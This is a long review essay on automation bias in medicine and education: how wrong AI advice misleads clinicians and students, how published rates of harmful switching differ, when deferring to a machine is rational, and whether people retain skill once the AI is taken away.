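The evidence on responsibility comes mainly from flight simulations, which *Check the box!* summarises. People showed less automation bias when the researchers held them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the idea that they otherwise leave responsibility to the machine, but it fits the effort explanation equally well, since accountability gives people a reason to make an effort. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as pilots flying alone.

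### Whether the bias requires several tasks at once

Automation bias can occur even when people have only one task. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) searched 890 papers and found 40 that met their criteria, six of them from health care. In people with a single task, the bias typically appeared when that task was diagnosis rather than monitoring and the machine's output was hard to verify. Re-reading a scan to check a program's diagnosis, for example, can take as much work as making the diagnosis unaided. The prevailing view in human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, had long been that the bias appears only when people juggle several tasks. A pilot who is navigating, talking to controllers and monitoring fuel, for instance, has good reason to leave one of these to a computer. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias depends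 on mental load, whether it comes from several tasks or from one difficult one.

Few of the studies they reviewed tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, and the reporting varied widely. The prescribing experiment, published the same year by a team that included both Lyell and Coiera, then tested the load explanation by making some scenarios more complex and interrupting participants in others. Neither change affected automation bias. The experiment supports the claim that a single task is enough to produce automation bias, but not the idea that more load means more bias. However, its harder scenarios may not have been hard enough to show an effect.

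### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

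| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. The radiologists did not rate the mammograms without suggestions, however, so the 60-point drop in accuracy among the inexperienced combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If they would have rated half of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions would account for about 30 points of the drop.

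The same limitation applies to a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

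Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. In this trial, training and the choice of whether to consult the AI did not protect physicians from bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

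In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's predictions. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. Of the 560 assisted judgements, 38 (about 7%) changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong prediction, and 29 changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one.

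By this measure, the changes towards the AI made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, even though the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. This is possible because an estimate can improve without crossing the threshold, for example by moving from 60% to 45% when the true value is 40%. The count of 38 probably includes some changes that the AI did not cause. An expert who first estimated 26% tumour cells in an image might have said 23% two weeks later even without the AI. A second reading without the AI would have shown how often that happens.

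Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The number of right answers lost to wrong predictions was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280. But in those cases the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With 19 cases in each group, this difference is only a hint. Across all the images, the experts moved more towards the AI's estimate under time pressure, with an average weight of 0.54 compared with 0.48 on a variant of the weight-of-advice measure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

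### Why the published rates differ so much

The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment went wrong on 80% of the images with wrong suggestions, while Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of 7%. These figures answer different questions, as data from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, make clear. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at a language model's answer with its cited sources, and then keep or change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Depending on what one counts and divides by, the rate of harmful switching is either negligible or alarming:

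| Event counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer changed to a wrong one | All 736 decisions | 3.1% |
| Right answer changed to a wrong one | 521 decisions in which the physician was right at first | 4.4% |
| Right answer abandoned after wrong advice | 48 decisions in which the physician was right and the model wrong | 35% |

(The last row counts 17 decisions. In the other six, the physician gave up a right answer that the model shared.)

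Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted judgements, so their 7% belongs with the first row. They compare it with the 6% to 11% range in the review by Goddard and colleagues. PSQH describes that range as how often clinicians overrode their own correct decisions in favour of wrong advice, which sounds more like the second row. The comparison is fair only if the earlier studies used the same denominator. PSQH also reports a pooled estimate that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so a risk of 20% would rise to about 25%.

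If a study divides the number of times people followed wrong advice by all their decisions, the resulting rate also cannot exceed the share of advice that was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which a program that reads lung tissue was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Even if the pathologists had copied every error, the rate could not have exceeded 2.3%. By contrast, the program in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Experiments with few participants need plenty of wrong advice to measure the bias, but a high error rate also gives people a reason to become suspicious. In the X-ray study, radiographers and students reported less trust by the end, after only three examinations each.

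A third difference is whether people answer before they see the advice. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the advice first, and 28% of radiologists and 42% of physicians from internal and emergency medicine gave a wrong diagnosis on both of the X-rays with wrong advice. Some of these physicians might have missed the diagnosis without advice. Answering first may also change how people treat the advice, so the two designs can produce different behaviour as well as different measurements.

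Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 papers and called automation bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*). It is well established that wrong advice misleads people, but not how often it does so in ordinary practice. Sánchez concludes from a review of clinical studies that the evidence on harm comes from single or weakly designed studies and cannot show how large or lasting the effects are.

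### When following the machine is the best policy

Suppose a program is right on 950 of 1,000 scans. A doctor who carefully checks every output catches 30 of the 50 errors but also overturns 2% of the right answers, which is 19. Checking therefore yields 11 more correct diagnoses. At five minutes per scan, each additional correct diagnosis takes about seven and a half hours of work. If she overturned 4% of the right answers instead, she would lose 38 and end up with eight fewer correct diagnoses than if she had not checked.

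In general, checking pays only if

c < [e·q − (1 − e)·r] · L

Here e is the machine's error rate, q is the share of its errors that a check catches, r is the share of its right answers that a check overturns, c is the cost of a check and L is the cost of a wrong decision. With the doctor's original figures, the expression in brackets is 0.011, so a check is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.1% of what a wrong decision costs. Checking may well be worthwhile for a possible cancer but not for a spelling correction.

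This doctor would follow some wrong outputs even under the best policy available to her, and each would count as a commission error. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people under heavy workload may similarly stop tracking how well a machine performs and rely on their earlier judgement of it, because getting new information takes more effort than it is worth. Alberdi and colleagues cite a related argument by Wickens and Dixon that operators often know a tool is unreliable but choose to depend on it anyway to save their attention for other tasks.

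The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment would also have done better by deferring to the model more often. They were right in 82.6% of decisions. Judging by the counts, copying the model every time would have raised that to 87.5%. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in the magazine Medical Economics, similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

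### Comparing people with the best possible decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, which depend on whether the machine turned out to be right, lead to contradictions. When people with a machine do better than people alone but worse than the machine alone, the obvious conclusion is that they followed it too little. But researchers who apply the usual definitions to such results often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people followed it too much.

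Chanda and colleagues' results can look like either over-reliance or under-reliance on the model. In 219 decisions, either the physician or the model was right at first, but not both. The physicians gave up 35% of their initially right answers, which looks like over-reliance. But they ended with the right answer in 141 of the 219 decisions and would have reached 171 by always copying the model, which looks like under-reliance.

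Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the machine's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her with a rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the better bet. Their measure splits the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

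R is the rational decision-maker's expected score and B is the person's. R₀ is the score from always following the machine or always following one's own judgment, whichever is higher. Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the machine as often as this person does. Reliance loss thus comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

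Suppose a doctor and a program disagree on 100 scans, each either benign or malignant. On 70 ordinary scans, the program is right 90% of the time. On the other 30, which show old scars, it is right only 20% of the time. The rational policy is to follow it on the ordinary scans and overrule it on those with scars.

| | Times the program is followed | Right answers | Wrong outputs followed | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
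|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational policy | 70 | 87 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the program | 100 | 69 | 31 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Doctor A: all ordinary scans, 20 scarred | 90 | 75 | 23 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Doctor B: 60 ordinary scans, 10 scarred | 70 | 73 | 14 | 0 | 0.78 |

Even the rational policy follows seven wrong outputs, so following a wrong output does not by itself show bias. Doctor B follows fewer wrong outputs than Doctor A but gets fewer answers right, because she also rejects correct ones. Telling Doctor A to trust the program less might help. Doctor B already relies on it as often as she should, but she needs to learn which scans it handles badly.

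Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three well-known experiments and found sources of loss in each that the original researchers had not considered. But the framework has an important limit as a test for automation bias, because it assumes that people form their own prediction on every case. Someone who relies on the machine's output instead of examining the case herself may have no prediction to compare it with.

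### The objection to "over-reliance"

Alberdi and colleagues object that the word "over-reliance" assumes a cause, that people trusted the tool too much, when it should only describe a result. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms so that readers do not overlook them. The software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases. Earlier studies had looked at averages and found that it either helped or had no effect. Complacency could not explain the harm, which occurred even among readers who said they mistrusted the software.

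Making a tool more sensitive usually also increases its false alarms. A reader has to work out why each mark is there, which takes time and attention, so she may be too distracted to finish her own search of the image and miss a cancer. This could happen even on an image where the tool's marks are correct. In another of their examples, a reader who would normally recall a patient with a borderline shadow waits to see whether the tool marks it, and does not recall the patient when it doesn't. Only the second reader relies on the tool, so telling readers to be more sceptical might help her but would not help the first.

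### What it takes to call deference a bias

To show that a person relied too much on a machine, researchers need more than a wrong output that the person followed. They need reason to think that the person would have done better without the machine, which requires an unaided comparison. Better evidence must also have been available and worth the effort of getting, given what the person could have known about the machine at the time. To show automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's sense, researchers also need evidence that the person searched less or disregarded what the search turned up.

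Skitka's students meet these conditions well, since they had instruments they knew were reliable and did worse than students without the aid. The prescribing research comes close, because it included participants without alerts and measured how often people consulted the references. The mammography experiment is weaker evidence of bias than it appears from its figures, because radiologists who recognised that the first ten suggestions were correct had reason to expect more of the same. Someone who initially expected the machine to be right half the time, and gave that expectation the weight of two cases, would now estimate its reliability at 11 out of 12, or 92%, although it was right on only 70% of the remaining images.

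Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as trust and reliance often fail to capture when a system is useful to clinicians. These measures also often fail to capture what clinicians learn, because deferring to a program can be rational and still prevent learning. Suppose a trainee reads scans correctly 80% of the time, the program is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she forms her own judgement on 1,000 scans before accepting the program's answer, it will correct her about 190 times. If she accepts its answer without forming a judgement, her patients receive the same diagnoses, but she gets none of those corrections.

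## What people have learned once the machine is taken away

A trainee who copies a program's diagnoses misses out on correction, and she also gets no practice in weighing the features of a nodule and reaching a decision. Having her commit to an answer before she sees the program's should be enough if the lack of correction matters more, but if the lack of practice does, a quick guess followed by the program's answer may teach her as little as copying. Experiments that test people with the program switched off point more towards the lack of practice.

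### Checking an answer and copying it

Trattner's Verification Learning Theory rests on practice. People judge claims with an assistant's verdict in view, then read a correct explanation. A check, in this theory, is an attempt to apply the relevant rule to the evidence before reading the explanation. An attempt that ends in a wrong answer still counts, but copying a right answer does not. The probability that a person checks a claim is

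q = T + (1 − T) · h

T is 1 if nobody can answer the question without checking, and 0 if copying the verdict is enough. The term h is the probability that a person checks voluntarily. It falls as the assistant seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and rises with the person's confidence in their own judgement. Each check adds one unit of strength to the memory of the rule. Reading the explanation without checking adds only ε, which Trattner assumes to be well below 1.

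Suppose ε is 0.1, so that reading an answer teaches a tenth as much as checking it, and someone practises on 40 claims. If she thinks the assistant is infallible and checks a quarter of the claims, she gains 10 units from checking and 3 from reading, for a total of 13 before any forgetting. If she has heard that it often errs and checks three quarters, she gains 31. If the question forces her to check every claim, for instance by asking which change to a trial would alter the verdict, she gains 40 whatever she thinks of the assistant. The theory therefore predicts that a seemingly infallible assistant teaches less (the accuracy paradox) only where people can copy the answer.

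The most questionable assumption is that ε is low. Trattner acknowledges that novices learn well from worked examples, and the more people learn from reading alone, the less it matters whether they check.

### Explanations with and without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three different questions about each of eight facts. One measured what they already knew, one came with help or feedback, and one tested them without help. The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. It was always right, but participants read that it was right "most of the time but not always".

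The researchers measured learning as the improvement between the initial question and the unaided test, divided by the largest improvement possible. Someone who went from half right to three quarters right would score 0.5. If the score fell, they divided the fall by the initial score. Every participant also practised some facts without the assistant. For some of these facts, participants found out only whether their answer was right, and for others they also read an explanation.

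| What the assistant showed | Participants | Learning with the assistant | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback | Learning from feedback plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, after the person had answered | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three forms of help improved people's answers while the help lasted, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced more learning than right-or-wrong feedback. The effect size r was 0.23, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. A replication found the same pattern. When the assistant also recommended a meal, people learned less than they did from feedback with an explanation (r = 0.15 when the recommendation came at the start and 0.28 when people answered before seeing it).

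Gajos and Mamykina suggest that a recommendation lets people skip the explanation. Someone who reads only that avocados are rich in fat, without a recommendation, still has to find the avocado and use that fact to choose a meal. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments did not directly measure what people were thinking.

The most informative result is that the answer-first design failed even though participants had committed to an answer that the assistant could contradict. They may have accepted or rejected its recommendation without connecting the explanation to what they knew. A lack of feedback probably does not explain the failure, because people who saw only explanations were also not told whether they or the assistant had been right, and they learned.

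No experiment compared the explanation-only design directly with the others. The contrast depends on comparing each design with the same two kinds of feedback, in separate groups of people. The screens also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise. Each participant practised only two or three facts in each condition, and half of the participants in the original experiment finished the whole test in six minutes or less. The explanation-only design also helped people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking more than it helped the rest, with scores of 0.388 and 0.255 respectively.

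*Althea* (2026) gives similar evidence from fact-checking. In a later session, participants judged five new claims without any tool. The two groups that had used different versions of an AI assistant got 60.8% and 58.7% right, about the same as the control group's 61.4%. People who had searched for evidence themselves did significantly better than all three groups.

### Learning the machine's mistakes

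People can also learn from a machine's wrong answers. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had participants diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. A sample with more dark cells than light was positive. (The colours were reversed for half of the participants.) Participants practised this rule until they could classify at least five of six samples correctly. Some then received advice from a fictitious AI system that was right on every kind of sample except those with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled positive.

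In an experiment with 169 psychology students, those given the advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 0.69 for those without it. This experiment had no unaided phase, so it shows only that people followed wrong advice. Two further experiments, with 396 online participants in total, included one. The table shows how often people misclassified samples with 40% dark cells.

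| Group | Initial phase | Later phase |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, then no advice (199-person experiment) | 35% | 18% |
| No advice in either phase (199-person experiment) | 6% | 5% |
| Advice, then no advice (197-person experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| No advice, then advice (197-person experiment) | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the biased system kept making its mistake on new samples after it was gone. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have learned a new rule from the advice, or may have needed time to start paying attention again. The first explanation fits the results better. Samples with 60% dark cells are as close to an even split as those the system got wrong, so general inattention should have produced errors on both kinds. But in the unaided phase, people who had received advice misclassified only 1% to 2% of the samples with 60% dark cells.

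A person who had moved the cut-off from 50% dark cells to somewhere between 30% and 40% would make this pattern of errors. She would also call evenly split samples positive, although the system had never advised on any. Participants who had received advice gave the answer consistent with its bias on an average of 2.91 of five such samples in one experiment and 3.72 in the other, compared with 2.15 and 2.65 in the comparison groups.

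This meets most of the definition of learning, since people's judgement changed on new cases they decided without the machine, but what they learned was wrong. They had a correct rule at the start, but they were not told which diagnoses were right, so they could mistake the machine's consistent error for information about borderline cases. Whether the change lasts is unknown, because the unaided phase came immediately after the aided one.

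Practicing without the system first or noticing its mistakes did not reliably protect people from its bias. In the 197-person experiment, people who began without advice still followed the biased system once it was introduced, and 81% of all participants said they had detected errors in its advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduces the inherited bias in a similar task. Evidence about the true diagnosis may not be enough to remove the bias, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

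### Fractions, reading and the willingness to keep trying

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with online participants in the United States. Participants worked through fractions or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others without it. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems. Sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

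| Task (participants analysed) | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the top row is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The final sample therefore kept 97% of those assigned to the AI group and only 74% of the control group. The improved design screened people with an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 6 points. It was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.24).

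A lower score can reflect less effort as well as less skill. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in problems solved, so skipping would account for about half of the gap if people could have solved every extra problem they skipped. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel harder by comparison. That could reduce effort for a few minutes without changing what a person knows, but the experiments did not test people again later to check.

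In the fraction experiments, people who entered a wrong answer saw the correct solution. Participants without AI therefore got both practice and corrections, while those with AI could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The results fit the proposed mechanism, but cannot show whether the loss of practice or the loss of corrections caused the harm.

Participants in the improved fraction experiment also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who said they had not used it. These differences are correlations and could be misleading, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who declined to use it did 12 points better than the control group, which had no assistant. Declining help cannot plausibly explain that advantage, so these people probably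 differed in ability or motivation, even though the groups did not differ significantly on the pretest.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* separates the effect of offering help from the effect of how people use it. Its 124 participants used a set of clues to put six objects in the correct order. During 20 minutes of practice, one group had no AI. Two other groups could use AI to reveal an object's position, losing a few points each time in one group and more in the other. Everyone took timed tests without AI before and after the practice.

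Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave only weak evidence of harm. The number of objects that people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The difference between no AI and cheap help was significant only at a lenient threshold (one-sided p < 0.10). The three groups were equally accurate at the end, but those who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI.

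In a statistical model, people who spent a larger share of their practice time working before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. One additional minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with a 1.5% rise in predicted accuracy and a 2.5% fall in response time. This fits Trattner's emphasis on what people do before they see an answer. But nobody assigned people to think longer, and those who thought longer may have been more motivated. The estimated association of 0.125 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.002, which is almost no association, to about twice the estimate.

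### School mathematics and a disputed loss

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment with about a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. They practised mathematics with their usual notes and textbook, with a GPT-4 chat assistant, or with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and then took an exam without AI. The paper reports that the ordinary assistant improved practice scores but lowered exam grades by 17%, while the tutor version largely avoided this harm.

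Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data in October 2026. They reproduced the original estimates, shown here as differences from the control group on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Practice with AI | Exam without AI | 95% interval for the exam, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | +0.137 | −0.054 | −0.124 to +0.015 |
| Tutor version | +0.361 | −0.004 | −0.042 to +0.033 |

The dispute is about how certain the harm is. The data contain 2,848 scores, but the experiment assigned whole classrooms to groups, and there were only 44 classrooms. Pupils in one classroom share a teacher and many other influences, so their scores are not independent evidence. The original analysis allowed for this with a standard correction that can understate uncertainty when there are few classrooms. A further problem is that six of the 13 classrooms given the ordinary assistant had teachers who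 taught no class in another group, so nobody could compare those teachers' classes with and without it.

The p-value for the ordinary assistant's harm was 0.020 with the original standard errors, but 0.112 and 0.104 with two methods designed for small numbers of classrooms. The estimated loss also fell from 0.054 to 0.020 when the model no longer adjusted for teachers. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the paper's title suggests, but it does not show that the assistant was harmless, because the interval includes losses more than twice the original estimate. The tutor's apparent advantage over the ordinary assistant on the exam also became uncertain, with the p-value rising from 0.038 to 0.144.

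In the reanalysis, pupils with the tutor still did far better during practice, but their advantage on the exam, if any, was probably no more than 0.033, less than a tenth of the practice gain. The exam came only minutes later and used problems paired with those from practice, so any learning should have been easy to detect.

### Whether skill, bias and self-knowledge change together

An overall test score can hide a serious bias acquired from a machine if accuracy on other cases holds steady or improves slightly. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which Vicente and colleagues gave 86 medical students a version of the tissue task. In the unaided phase, students who had worked with the biased system misclassified 26% of the samples on which it had erred, compared with 1% for students who had worked alone. On the other samples, the first group's error rate was about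 zero and the second group's was 2%.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single shift in the cut-off could have caused both results by making people more willing to call any borderline sample positive. The results therefore do not prove that skill and bias change independently.

The same ambiguity affects an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente (2026) with medical students. Some received only an AI's advice, while others also learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. On later unaided cases that depended on an unstated diagnostic rule, the students with feedback scored 56% and those with advice alone scored 48%. But the correct answer to all of these cases was "positive". On cases that depended on rules the students already knew, those with feedback scored 74% and those without it scored 78%, and the two groups' overall scores were almost equal. The students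 with feedback may have discovered the unstated rule, or they may have become more inclined to answer "positive".

The evidence on self-knowledge is thinner. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite work by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which people's logical reasoning improved with AI help, but they remained poor judges of how well they did with it. None of the four experiments that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues examine in detail tracks skill, bias and self-knowledge in the same people after the machine is taken away, so how the three change together remains largely untested.

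### Practice over weeks and years

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI and could change their answers. They then judged new items alone. During the discussions, the AI persuaded them to change 81% of their wrong answers, and their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points.

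This switching produced no measurable learning. Unaided accuracy at the start of the last session was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, though chance could explain the difference (95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Accuracy on new items immediately after the discussions fell by 15.3 points over the month, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. As in the answer-first meal experiment, participants committed to an answer and then saw it correctly contradicted, but did not get better at judging new cases.

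The fall after the discussions is much weaker evidence that AI damaged their skill, because the study had no group without AI, the later news items may have been harder, and participants may have tired by the end of a session. Rani and colleagues note that the smaller change at the start of sessions suggests some recovery between sessions.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined several years of data from the mathematics platform ALEKS. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to manipulate a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Response times showed no such change in supervised tests, where students could not freely use AI.

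To measure what students retained, the researchers used 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%). A fall of 25% in the odds would lower a student's chance of answering correctly from 70% to about 64%.

These data cover ordinary study over a much longer period than any of the experiments, but they do not show who used AI, and the study times and test answers come from separate datasets. Something else that affected word problems more than graph problems could have contributed to the decline. But on unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to word problems rose sharply, so a general decline in students' ability or a change in the curriculum is a less likely explanation.

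### Experienced professionals

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lira and colleagues in which practising with AI improved people's later unaided writing. This result and the meal experiments make it hard to defend a general claim that machine help prevents learning.

These results are also hard to generalise to experienced professionals. Most participants were students or online workers with little at stake, and most took the unaided test within minutes of the machine being taken away. Gajos and Mamykina note that experts making consequential decisions might examine a machine's output more deeply than their participants did. Experts also know more about the subject, which could help them interpret and learn from an explanation that a novice would only copy.

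The few results from professionals give limited support to that hope. Trattner cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2026) in which management consultants with GPT-4 did better on data-science tasks. When they later answered questions without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) observed that after doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, they found fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when working without it. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or working conditions could have contributed.

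Doctors who already know how to find adenomas risk losing that skill through disuse, whereas students learning fractions risk never acquiring the skill at all. A short experiment can show that novices failed to learn, but detecting skill loss in experts would require months of normal work with the machine, a comparable group working without it, and unaided tests of both groups.

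## Learning from outcomes that the machine was wrong

Participants in the tissue experiments kept making the biased system's mistake after the system was removed, and nobody had told them which diagnoses were right. Outcomes can supply that information. A biopsy shows whether a program was right to call a nodule malignant, and a patient's recovery is some evidence of whether a program's treatment advice was good. But a doctor sees biopsy results only for the patients she sends for biopsy, and sees how patients do on a drug only if she prescribes it. If she follows the program's advice in these decisions, that advice affects which of the program's mistakes she can discover.

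### Two experiments with a false label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (July 2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether physicians notice an AI's mistake when they see every patient's outcome. They recruited 241 physicians online and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed the attention checks. These 223 had about 12 years of experience on average. Each physician imagined treating 60 patients who had an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and the other 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician saw only the label, chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

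The labels were false. In one experiment, with 105 of the physicians, the drug worked equally well in both groups: 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. In the other, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective), with 50 marked as moderately effective. The researchers took the right answer to be the difference between two recovery rates, a standard measure that *When Success Is Not Enough* explains:

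Δp = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without the drug)

This gives 70 − 20 = 50 for the working drug and 70 − 70 = 0 for the useless one.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Rated effectiveness | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
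| Useless drug | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and believed it worked better for them. In the experiment where the drug worked, the false labels would have harmed real patients. If the physicians had treated the "lowly sensitive" group as often as the other group, about five more of its 30 patients would have recovered.

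The physicians also thought that the useless drug worked, even in patients whom the AI had labelled as having low sensitivity to it. Psychologists call this a causal illusion, which *Reducing the causal illusion* defines as the belief that one event causes another when it does not. It is most common when people give a treatment often and most patients recover anyway.

### What the physicians could see

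A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves about three untreated. To learn what the drug does for that group, she has to compare the 27 treated patients with those three. The table shows roughly what the average physician saw, calculated from the treatment and recovery rates and rounded to whole patients.

| Experiment | AI's label | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|
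| Working drug | Highly sensitive | 19 of 27 | 1 of 3 |
| Working drug | Lowly sensitive | 12 of 17 | 3 of 13 |
| Useless drug | Highly sensitive | 16 of 23 | 5 of 7 |
| Useless drug | Lowly sensitive | 8 of 11 | 13 of 19 |

Three patients are too few for a reliable comparison. If each has a 20% chance of recovering, there is about an even chance that none will, and the drug will then seem to raise the recovery rate from zero to 70%. If one recovers, the drug will seem to raise the rate from 33% to 70%. But small numbers alone cannot explain the high ratings, because these errors go in both directions and would roughly cancel out across a hundred physicians.

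A more likely explanation is that physicians paid little attention to the untreated patients. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in each experiment. Anyone who looked only at treated patients would give that answer whether or not the drug worked. So would anyone who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who get better, since the scale did not mention a comparison.

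Neither explanation accounts for the drug's lower ratings in the "lowly sensitive" group, where treated patients recovered just as often. Physicians may have judged the drug by the number of recoveries instead of the recovery rate. With the working drug, they saw about 12 treated patients recover in the "lowly sensitive" group and 19 in the other. With the useless drug, they saw about 8 and 16. In line with this, physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients rated the drug as more effective for them, with correlations of 0.40 for the working drug and 0.57 for the useless one. But physicians may also have prescribed the drug more because they came to believe in it during the experiment.

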